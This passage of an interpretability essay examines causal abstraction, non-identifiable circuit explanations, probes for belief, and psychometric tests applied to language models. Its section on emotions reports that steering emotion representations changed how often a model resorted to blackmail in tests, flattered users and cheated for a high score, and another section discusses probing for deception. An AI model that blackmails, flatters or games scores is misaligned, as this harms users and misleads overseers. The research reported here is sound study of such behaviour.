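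3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The thirteen-unit network violates the second assumption. First pairs of (0,0) and (1,1) both leave $h_1$ and $h_2$ at 0, so no translation of the hidden layers could recover $x_1$. Larger networks usually lose less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly represents every input differently.

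A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose another network solves the puzzle and has a layer of two units that responds differently to each of the sixteen inputs. Read as binary numbers, the inputs run from 0 to 15, so (0,0,1,1) is 3 and (1,0,0,1) is 9. A researcher wants to show that the layer stores $x_1$ as a separate variable. She chooses a translation with two new coordinates, both equal to the input's number. Each coordinate now contains the entire input, so she can read $x_1$ off the first one.

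Next she patches the first coordinate from a run on input 9 into a run on input 3. This produces the combination (9,3), which never occurs in an ordinary run, so she is free to decide which activations it stands for. Her algorithm would take $x_1 = 1$ from input 9 and everything else from input 3. That gives (1,0,1,1), for which the answer is no. She therefore lets (9,3) stand for some unused activations that make the network answer no. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Once she has done the same for all 240 combinations of two different numbers, the network's answer matches her algorithm's for every patch of the first coordinate.

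This score comes entirely from the translation, which contains a table of 240 answers. The researcher credits the network with a computation that the table performs. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe their general proof, which builds such a translation layer by layer, as a form of extreme overfitting.

They also tried to learn translations from data, because a proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. They scored each translation by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For the matching-pairs puzzle, they used objects made of four numbers each and a small network with 16 units per hidden layer. Translations limited to rotations and reflections did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores its comparisons. Flexible non-linear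 translations scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so their scores no longer indicated a location. The most flexible translation scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

The results on language models were more extreme. For the task about Mary and John, the algorithm had a single inner variable, which recorded whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear translations scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. These models also break the fifth assumption, so the problem is even worse than the theorem implies. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a translation with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. These scores would therefore not count as evidence under a null test on random copies, as used for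 probes.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed near 50%, about what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no task. Further experiments suggested that the translation was too limited to find the match, since the network seems to keep the information. So even when the theorem guarantees that a match exists in principle, a search may not find it in practice, but this difficulty isn't a reliable safeguard.

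### Restricting the translations

One response is to allow only linear translations, which include rotations. In the recarved puzzle, this rules out the second description of a layer that holds only $B_1$ and $B_2$, because $D_2$ depends on whether the two are equal, and no linear rule can compute that. The restriction also has a justification independent of this result. Each layer begins by adding up weighted activations, so the next layer can easily use information stored along a direction.

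The evidence is fairly good but incomplete. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as we would expect if the translations track something the model learned. But Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored a symbol's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although some variables take up several dimensions.

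Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but admit they can't justify it formally. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task themselves. Researchers who allow only linear translations may miss variables that the network stores in another way, but if they allow nonlinear ones, even a perfect score may be no evidence that the network computes the algorithm.

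Even with linear translations, the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, tests less than the formal condition requires because it compares only final answers rather than complete lists of values. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the score does not take account of the algorithm's variables or how they are connected, and they built a method that does not use the algorithm.

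In their example, a model reads that coconuts are brown and has to choose their colour from four options labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The researcher lists the four labels and states the rule that, after a patch from a question whose correct option is fourth, the model should answer A instead of C. She doesn't say how the model finds the right option. The method uses such rules to learn a small set of directions to patch. With the same data and training budget, it did about as well on a standard benchmark as a method that had the correct answers from a full algorithm.

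The directions found this way encode the position of the correct option, or at least control the answer as if they did. That is a success on the causal-network view, but anyone who requires an explanation to identify components has reason for caution. A high score is evidence only that the algorithm gives the same answers as the network under these patches, and any other algorithm that gives those answers would get the same score.

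### Judging by new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem differently. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some translation can match to it, but they deny that all these algorithms explain its behaviour equally well. They think it would be hard to ask for more than a perfect match under interventions if the goal were to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But people usually want to know what a network will do with untried inputs or after further training.

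Suppose a child can solve the puzzle with shapes and faces. If she does this by comparing the two comparisons, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to solve it with arrows. If she fails, she hasn't learned the general method. Huang and colleagues (2025) successfully made similar predictions about language models. After using linear translations to locate an algorithm's variables, they could predict how models would handle variants of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant may give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

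A translation that consists of a table fails this test, because the table doesn't determine the answer for an input outside it. Sutter and colleagues observed such a failure when a translation they had learned from sentences with one set of names scored low on sentences with different names. The translation still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so "new inputs" has to mean inputs that differ in some important way from those used to find the translation.

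The comparing and counting networks show why this matters for components. They agree on the original sixteen inputs, and the three-variable algorithm is true of both. On the input (0.5,0,0.5,0), $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5. The comparing network finds no difference between them and answers yes, while the counting network adds them, gets 1, and answers no. A researcher could predict both answers from knowing what the later units do, but not from the three-variable algorithm alone.

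The algorithm that best predicts a network's behaviour may also not be the one that best explains it. A network might solve the puzzle for every input except one, where it treats two different faces as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly, but under that algorithm we could not say that the network had made a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still explain more, and that an internal state can be called a representation of sameness only if it can be wrong.

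This is a strong reply to the theorem, but it changes what causal abstraction achieves. The condition with $\tau$ and $\omega$ was supposed to decide whether a network implements a given algorithm. On this account, the condition is only a minimum requirement, and the choice between algorithms depends mostly on which new cases someone cares about. If two algorithms make the same predictions for all of those cases, the reply gives no reason to prefer either, except perhaps simplicity.

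### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the field's own tests. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it passes the tests and all its rivals fail. To check every candidate, they trained tiny networks on logical functions, starting with XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first network had two hidden layers of three units each.

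They followed both of the field's usual strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

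The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and look for its variables in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR here, but found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to groups of units and get a perfect patching score. Both algorithms had some of these perfect assignments, so the tests didn't establish which algorithm the network uses or where its variables are.

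One unit can have several labels. In the counting network, the unit for $p + q$ holds 0, 1 or 2. It computes "$p$ or $q$" if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as true, and "$p$ and $q$" if she counts only 2 as true. Only the first label works in that network, because with the second the labels don't determine the answer. But if the network had two copies of the unit, each with half the weight, she could label one copy "or" and the other "and", and the labels would fit every ordinary run.

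The problem gets worse when a network has more units than it needs. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The number of explanations fell as a network was trained on more logical functions at once, up to about four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

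These counts depend on how strict the tests are. The circuit test compares outputs only in ordinary runs, so a circuit can pass it and still fail under a further intervention, as in the earlier example of two units that both copy the input. Méloux and colleagues also note that the full theory of causal abstraction is stricter than the patching score, because it requires an explanation to account for all the network's states. Stricter tests would probably eliminate many of the 45,543 explanations. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

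Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The problem could still vanish in large language models, since they are trained to do so much at once, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects this to show why it would happen.

They leave open whether an explanation must be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and few worry about which is correct. Someone who wants to control a network may not worry either, but someone who wants to know how it works has more reason to, because the rival explanations attribute different steps to the same units.

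### Comparing families of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose that if many algorithms fit one network, it may be easier to find out whether two networks work in the same way than to describe how they work. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

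To apply it, they take two models and make variants of each by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's internal activations resemble those of its own variant more than the other model's do. Activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other and back again. If both models use the same method, a model's own variant should have no advantage over the other model. In each of $n$ rounds they make this comparison once from each side, and $s$ is the number of times the model's own variant is at least as close. The score, called congruity, is

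$1 - \left|\dfrac{s}{n} - 1\right|$

The score is 1 if the variant wins half the comparisons ($s = n$) and 0 if it always wins ($s = 2n$).

Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks whose methods they knew, using the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution scored high. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting solutions, so the score also reflects how closely two methods are related. On the task about Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 across the two families but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

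The method would probably distinguish the comparing network from the counting network. On the sixteen inputs, a linear map can turn the comparing network's second hidden layer into the counting network's, but no map can do the reverse, because the number of pairs that differ doesn't determine which ones differ.

This is useful for applying a finding from a small model to a large one, but the earlier difficulties remain. Measuring similarity with linear maps again assumes that networks store information linearly. To make the variants, a researcher must already know which parts are irrelevant, so an incomplete circuit would produce the wrong variants. A high score shows that whatever explains one model should explain the other, but it doesn't identify any component of that explanation.

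### Choosing among components

A defender of the causal-network view can accept many of these results. The 159 assignments in the XOR network all correctly predict what certain patches do, and these predictions are compatible with one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that even a match through an unrestricted translation seems faultless on a purely interventionist theory, because it allows complete control over the network in terms that people understand. But such a theory also gives no grounds for rejecting an algorithm for the Mary and John task "found" in a model with random weights. Anyone who wants to reject that result has to add a condition to the causal evidence, such as a limit on the translations or a requirement of success on new inputs.

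Patching results evidently leave open what the parts do, and so does the mechanist's component requirement. Each of the 45,543 circuit-first explanations lists parts, gives every part a logical operation and shows how the parts connect. They all have the required form, but most of them are incompatible with one another.

She could try requiring experiments to keep a component's activity within its ordinary range. Applied to whole layers, this rule would exclude the patched combinations in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, which stand for activations that the network never reaches by itself. But it would also exclude most legitimate patches, because mixing two runs of a large network usually produces activations that no single input produces. A rule about single variables would be less strict, but the coordinates in the proof satisfy it, since each takes only values that it has in ordinary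 runs.

Evidence from outside the patching experiment helps more. In the network that adds on a circle, researchers could find the five frequencies in the weights before they measured any behaviour, so they could not keep adjusting the translation to make the algorithm fit. Choosing the translation on one set of inputs and testing it on a very different set gives similar protection. Neither precaution guarantees that only one explanation will remain.

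## How network internals differ from latent variables in psychology

Psychologists explain behaviour by quantities they can't observe, such as extraversion and intelligence, so they often face rival explanations that fit the same evidence. They infer these *latent variables* from patterns in people's answers, and they have argued since at least the 1940s about what the variables are. A researcher who says that a language model has a belief or an emotion can look inside the model, so she can settle some, but not all, of the questions that psychologists can't.

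### Two test items and one correlation

Suppose a questionnaire asks people whether they usually make the first move in social situations, and whether they make friends quickly in a new place. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the other. The usual explanation is that both answers depend on how extraverted a person is. The simplest latent variable model is

$x_i = \lambda_i\eta + \varepsilon_i$

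Here $x_i$ is a person's answer to item $i$, and $\eta$ is her level of the latent variable. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the answer depends on $\eta$, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects the answer. Psychologists usually standardise the answers and the latent variable, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A loading is then the correlation between an item and the latent variable (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*).

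Let the loadings be 0.8 and 0.7, and let the errors be unrelated to $\eta$ and to each other. The correlation between the two items is then

$\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$

Now suppose there is no latent variable, and making the first move helps people make friends. If $x_2 = 0.56x_1 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is an error unrelated to $x_1$, the correlation is again 0.56, and it can be the same if the influence runs the other way. A psychologist who has only the two sets of answers can't tell these models apart, however many people she asks.

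Adding items can rule out some causal models, but not all of them. A third item with a loading of 0.6 has correlations of 0.48 with the first item and 0.42 with the second. A chain in which item 1 affects item 2, which affects item 3, would give a correlation of only $0.56 \times 0.42 \approx 0.24$ between items 1 and 3, so the observed 0.48 rules it out. But if item 1 also affects item 3 directly, the model fits all three correlations again, with $x_3 = 0.36x_1 + 0.22x_2$ plus an error.

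The latent variable model can be tested with four items. It predicts that $r_{12}r_{34}$, $r_{13}r_{24}$ and $r_{14}r_{23}$ are all equal, where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between items 1 and 2, and so on. Equal products give some support to a common cause, because direct influences between the items would produce the same pattern only if their strengths happened to have the right values. That could still happen, so even a perfect fit doesn't prove that the latent variable exists.

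### What psychologists take latent variables to be

In 1948, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished *intervening variables*, which only summarise relations between observable things, from *hypothetical constructs*, which are unobserved things that supposedly exist and have effects. If extraversion is an intervening variable, the word is shorthand for a pattern of answers, and there is little point in asking whether it is real. If it is a hypothetical construct, a psychologist who uses it makes a claim about something in the person, and that claim may be false.

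A linear probe's output is an intervening variable, because it is a weighted sum of activations that anyone can calculate. A researcher who calls this sum the model's belief is treating it as a hypothetical construct.

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to test claims about such constructs, which Freiesleben (2026) describes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of laws and expected correlations that links it to other constructs and to things people can measure. To validate a test of reasoning, a psychologist checks whether its scores correlate with scores for other abilities as the theory predicts.

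Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that the latent variable model makes little sense unless the variable exists and causes the answers. A year later they used this idea to define a valid test. Freiesleben quotes them as writing that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size".

They also warned in 2003 that a model of the differences between people may not describe what happens within a person. For example, people who type fast may make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But any one of them will probably make more mistakes if she speeds up.

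In the network theory of psychopathology, which Borsboom later helped to develop, "depression" is the name of a cluster of symptoms that sustain one another and need not have a common cause, such as a hidden illness. According to the theory, insomnia makes people tired, tiredness makes it hard for them to concentrate, and failing at work keeps them awake with worry. This resembles the causal-network view because it explains the symptoms with variables and the arrows between them. The realists' model doesn't describe a mechanism either, because an arrow from extraversion to each answer leaves out how extraversion produces that answer.

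Experiments could in principle decide between a common cause and direct influence. The direct model predicts that people would make friends faster if a psychologist got them to make the first move more often and changed nothing else, while the latent variable model predicts no change. The philosopher Markus Eronen has argued that psychologists can hardly ever change one variable alone. Their interventions change many variables at once, which makes them fat-handed in the sense used earlier for experiments on wholes and parts. A therapy meant to reduce worry may also improve sleep and mood, and the psychologist can check for these side effects only with more questionnaires.

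### What researchers can do with an activation

An activation differs from a latent variable in each of the ways that cause psychologists trouble.

| | Latent variable, such as extraversion | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Psychologists estimate it from answers, with error | Researchers read the number itself |
| Setting it | Treatments usually change other things too | Researchers overwrite it and leave everything earlier in the run alone |
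| Repeating the test | People remember the last test, and they change | The same input gives the same activation |
| Locating it | Nobody can point to it in the brain | It has a known unit, layer and place in the text |

In the example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, someone who knows both answers exactly can still only estimate $\eta$, and her best estimate is typically wrong by about half a standard deviation. In the thirteen-unit network, by contrast, she can read $h_1$ without error, and its value on the input (1,0,0,0) is 1.

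Setting an activation removes the ambiguity that the two test items left. Over the network's sixteen inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ have a correlation of −1/3 because they are never above zero together. This correlation comes entirely from the inputs that the two units share, though by itself it could also suggest that one unit suppresses the other. On the input (0,1,0,0), however, setting $h_1$ to 1 leaves $h_2$ at 1, and setting $h_2$ to 0 leaves $h_1$ at 0.

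Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say that one advantage of studying a language model rather than a person is that researchers can read and edit its internals exactly. They add that a model is easy to reset, since each new conversation starts from the same state. Models usually generate text partly at random, but a researcher can fix the random choices too.

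All this depends on having the model's weights. A researcher who can only send questions to a company's model and read its answers is in much the same position as a psychologist.

### Hidden factors behind the activations

Some researchers nonetheless place latent variables *behind* the activations. In causal representation learning, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers assume that hidden variables which people could understand, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produce the data through an unknown process:

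$\mathbf{x} = g(\mathbf{c})$

These methods aim to infer the latent variables $\mathbf{c}$ from the data $\mathbf{x}$. When researchers apply them to a language model, the data are the model's activations. An activation therefore corresponds to a test answer in psychology, and researchers still have to infer the latent variables.

Knowing the activations exactly doesn't reveal the hidden factors. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1 = c_1 + c_2$ and $a_2 = c_1 - c_2$, where $c_1$ is how positive a text is and $c_2$ is how much of it concerns sport. One researcher could say that the hidden factors are $c_1$ and $c_2$, another could say that they are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and both accounts would reproduce every activation.

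Pairs of texts can help to choose between the two accounts. If two texts differ only in how positive they are, $a_1$ and $a_2$ change by the same amount. This is one change under the first account and two under the second. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from pairs of texts in which some concepts change. Under the method's assumptions, they recover the factors that vary between the texts, except for their order and scale. They can't determine, for instance, whether sentiment runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

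This theory assumes there is a true set of hidden variables to recover. Joshi and colleagues admit that interpretability researchers have no list of true concepts to check their results against. They prefer to ask what a researcher can discover with the tests and edits available to her.

*UniCog* (2026) comes even closer to psychology. It treats a language model's activations as observations that depend on a "latent mind", a vector $Z$ with its own probability distribution. The activations exist whether or not this theory is right, but the status of the latent mind is as uncertain as that of extraversion, and reading the activations precisely doesn't make it less so.

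### From a vector to a belief

A researcher can observe the vector a layer holds, but she has to infer that it is the model's belief, its fear or its intention to deceive. That inference depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement measures the property it is named after.

Calling a network's internal state "deception" can imply more than its activations show. If a probe marks a sentence as false while the model asserts it, the model may be trying to deceive someone, it may be writing a liar's lines in a play, or the probe may be wrong. Measuring the activations more precisely wouldn't settle which, because the researcher already has their exact values.

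In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) argues that researchers need more evidence for more ambitious claims. If a researcher uses a language model to sort texts, checking its accuracy may be enough, but she needs far more evidence to claim that a model simulates anxiety when it endorses the statement "I am anxious".

Freiesleben asks whether interpretability research can support Borsboom's demanding kind of validity, under which a reasoning test is valid only if a reasoning capability exists in the model and causes its scores. Finding the circuits responsible might show this, but Freiesleben argues that researchers' successes mostly concern narrow matters, such as addition or particular places like the Golden Gate Bridge. He wants robust links between internal structures and the wide range of behaviour that counts as reasoning before he accepts that the capability is real in this sense.

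Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, in which researchers write down the expected relations between abilities before they design any tests. For example, one theory of human abilities links reasoning to working memory, and researchers don't expect reasoning to correlate with emotional intelligence. It is easy to test the same language models on many tasks, whereas testing the same people on many abilities is slow. Some studies suggest that models reason very well but have poor working memory. That would conflict with the human theory, and either the theory or the tests could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because researchers have only begun to properly check their tests for language models.

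His caution about broad capabilities is reasonable, but a researcher who relied only on correlations between test scores would give up the main advantage of studying a network. Two scores may rise together because the tasks depend on one capability, or because larger models do better at everything. The correlation leaves the cause open, as does the 0.56 correlation between the two questionnaire items. With access to the weights, she can ablate a part of the network that one task needs and check whether performance on the other task also falls. Freiesleben mentions a proposal to treat the accounts of validity as complementary, with causal interpretations wherever they are possible. Such interpretations are possible more often in a neural network than in a person.

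### Standards for belief

Psychologists and economists can learn about people's beliefs by offering bets. If someone can have a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it snows, her choice shows which she thinks more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. They suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in working out what to write. A candidate should meet four standards, each of them to a degree:

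- **Accuracy:** the beliefs a researcher decodes are mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they respect logic and don't depend on wording. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output.

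A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it detects. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy, but the statements, which included "Paris is the capital of France", never contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether two ideas usually go together would fail in this way, because it would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one, and so score 50% on an equal mixture.

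Coherence alone is no better, because properties other than truth also obey the rules of logic, at least roughly. Among sentences that a researcher knows for certain to be true or false, "true and easy to check online" may apply to the same ones as "true". She can't easily separate the two properties, because they tend to differ on sentences whose truth nobody has settled.

There is mild evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, since people would find it hard to use a representation that changed from subject to subject. Because this reason concerns what people can use, uniformity is a strange condition for whether the model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that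 a model that tracked truth in separate ways for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, but without a single representation of them.

The standard of use is the one that interventions can test. Earlier experiments showed that a network may not use information that a probe can decode perfectly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a hypothetical model that must choose what to take out in the rain. If a researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

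This standard requires a representation both to affect the output and to play the role of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein see a difficulty with the second requirement, because true beliefs help a truthful speaker to inform people and a liar to deceive them. To predict what a change in belief should do, a researcher needs to know what else the model computes and what it does with the result, and nobody has such an account of a large language model. Their standard is therefore close to the component requirement, because whether a vector that affects the output is a belief depends on how it works with the model's other parts.

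Later studies test parts of this. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats use as behavioural and compares the probabilities researchers elicit from a model with the decisions it makes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in the probabilities from probes. It treats these probabilities as estimates based on the model's representations, not as direct observations of the model's confidence.

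*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a latent variable model to belief. Researchers ask a language model many questions about the same case, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. If the model acts as if it had a belief about the case, a single number should be enough to reconstruct all its answers fairly well. This is a fair test of whether attributing beliefs to the model helps predict its answers. But a model could pass without any one part that holds the number, so passing would support belief only as an intervening variable.

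### Giving questionnaires to language models

Several studies have given personality questionnaires to language models and compared their average scores with people's. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether such scores mean anything. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in Britain, and about 400 times to each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One has 60 items measuring six ordinary traits, including honesty-humility, and the other has 42 items measuring four "dark" traits, including psychopathy and sadistic cruelty.

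GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on sadistic cruelty looked alarming because it was higher than people's, but its scores on different traits weren't related in the way people's are. People who score high on honesty-humility tend to score low on psychopathy, and the correlation in the human sample was −0.57. It was −0.24 for GPT-4, −0.02 for GPT-4 Turbo and +0.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose higher honesty-humility scores tended to go with higher psychopathy scores.

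Peereboom and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for latent variables that would explain the correlations between items. In the human sample, the items for each trait mostly grouped together, although the standard six-factor model fitted only moderately well. The GPT models' answers to the dark-trait items had too little in common to justify the analysis. On the other questionnaire, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. For the other two models, the main factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, which suggests that it reflects how items are worded rather than a trait.

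Peereboom and colleagues treated the repeated answers of one model as a population of different people, which they acknowledge is a weakness of the study. If a model is more like a single person, the repetitions vary only by chance, and no trait could show up in the variation. They reply that the dark traits should still have correlated with honesty in the expected direction. This isn't convincing, because one person's answers on 400 occasions would vary with her moods and slips, which needn't follow the pattern of differences between people. Borsboom and his co-authors had already warned that variation within a person may not match the differences between people.

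Sühr and colleagues tried to approximate a population by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to answer a standard questionnaire as 100 different characters, each with a short description such as "I love to hike". In human samples, the answers separate into five traits, but none of the models' answers did, with or without the characters.

Another experiment measured how much respondents agree with statements regardless of content. If someone gives 5 out of 5 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", reversing the second score gives 1, which leaves a gap of 4. Averaged over many items, this gap was close to zero in a sample of about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

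So these questionnaires did not measure in the models what they measure in people, though the models may still have had stable dispositions. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Even consistent answers would not show what produces them, and neither study examined the models' internals.

### Psychological structure inside the models

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, did examine the models' internals. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which cover 16 traits and states, including empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. For each student and each questionnaire, they put the student's answers to that questionnaire into the prompt and asked a language model to answer the other six as that student. They did this with 14 versions of the open models Llama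 3 and Qwen 2.5. Because each prompt used a real person's answers, the study avoids treating chance variation as a population.

The larger models reproduced the correlations between human traits but exaggerated them. Hsu and colleagues measured this with a slope, which is 1 if the model's correlations are overall as strong as people's. The slope was about 0.5 in the smallest models with instruction training and 1.53 in the largest. We should expect some exaggeration because errors in people's answers weaken the human correlations, as in the first example, where one shared trait produced a correlation of only 0.56. Correcting for this still left slopes between 1.19 and 1.39 in the models with at least 7 billion parameters.

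To study the activations, they gave each model prompts with extremely high or extremely low answers for one trait at a time, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This gave one direction for each of the 16 traits. They then checked whether traits that go together in people had directions that were close together in the model. Separately, they trained probes to predict answers from the activations just before the model responds, and calculated a slope from the predicted answers.

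| Model | Match between directions and human correlations | Slope of the model's answers | Slope from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, instruction-trained | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 0.13 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-trained | 0.37 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B, base | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.63 |

(A base model has learned only to predict text. The instruction-trained version has had further training to follow requests.)

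The match of 0.66 between the directions and the human pattern is striking, and across all 14 models a better match went with a steeper slope in the answers. But the base models cast doubt on the idea that the directions produce the answers. The correlations among Llama 8B base's answers were about as strong as people's, although its directions bore no relation to the human pattern. Either the model produces its answers in some other way, or this method of finding directions misses the one it uses.

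The probe results are even harder to interpret, partly because Hsu and colleagues found that fitting the probe itself inflates the slope. Each prompt also contains a student's answers to one questionnaire, so the activations presumably carry those answers. A probe trained on the students' real answers could learn which answers go together, even if the model had never connected them. When Hsu and colleagues shuffled the activations between students, the slope for the instruction-trained Llama 8B fell from 1.70 to 0.25. The predictions therefore depend on the particular student, but the connection between questionnaires could still come from either the model or the probe.

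Hsu and colleagues also added directions to the activations to see whether the model's answers would change in the human pattern. In one run on Llama 8B, the changes had a correlation of 0.28 with the human pattern. In another run, with directions found differently, the correlation was 0.14, which could easily be chance. In their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, they wrote that the findings suggest language models encode structured representations aligned with psychological constructs. In the full paper, they wrote more cautiously that the results don't show that the measured directions mediate the answers.

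*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) finds a similar match on a larger scale. It compares directions for more than 380 traits in Qwen 2.5 7B with people's ratings of fictional characters, and the two structures agree closely. These studies provide evidence that a model contains information about how traits go together in people. A model could have that information without having any of the traits, just as a reader can know that cruel characters are seldom generous without being cruel or generous.

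### Emotions in activations

The same caution applies to emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing these representations changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in tests, flattered users and cheated to get a high score. Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and don't infer that the model feels anything.

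Zare checks this finding against Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The evidence is strongest for use, because the interventions changed behaviour. But in people an emotion also affects attention, memory and readiness to act together, and nobody has shown this in a model. Coherence has some support, since the model represents related emotions in similar ways. Zare regards uniformity as unproven. Accuracy has no direct counterpart, because fear isn't true or false, though it can suit a situation or not. The evidence that these representations affect behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for calling them emotions.

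Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, make a bolder claim about jealousy. Psychologists hold that people feel one kind of jealousy when someone outdoes them at something that matters to them. Shou and Guan looked for these two factors, superiority and relevance, in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated 200 pairs of short texts for each factor, and two researchers checked them. In one pair, a singer goes off-key at a talent show, and the next performer is either superb or just as bad. Shou and Guan averaged the difference in activations between the two texts in each pair to get a direction for superiority.

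The day of the week served as a placebo, since a story set on a Tuesday should arouse no more jealousy than one set on a Thursday. In the middle and late layers, the directions for superiority and relevance predicted how far the activations pointed towards jealousy, but the weekday direction hardly did. Pushing the activations along the first two directions changed the models' ratings of jealousy, while pushing them along the weekday direction had little effect.

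The placebo is a good idea, and it follows psychologists' practice of checking that a test does *not* measure something irrelevant. But the day of the week is an easy comparison, and sadness or anger would be a harder one. Shou and Guan also kept only the pairs that a model had already labelled as they did, which makes the near-perfect accuracy of their directions less impressive. They chose the size of each push to produce an effect, so a separate check is needed to see whether it stayed within the model's ordinary range.

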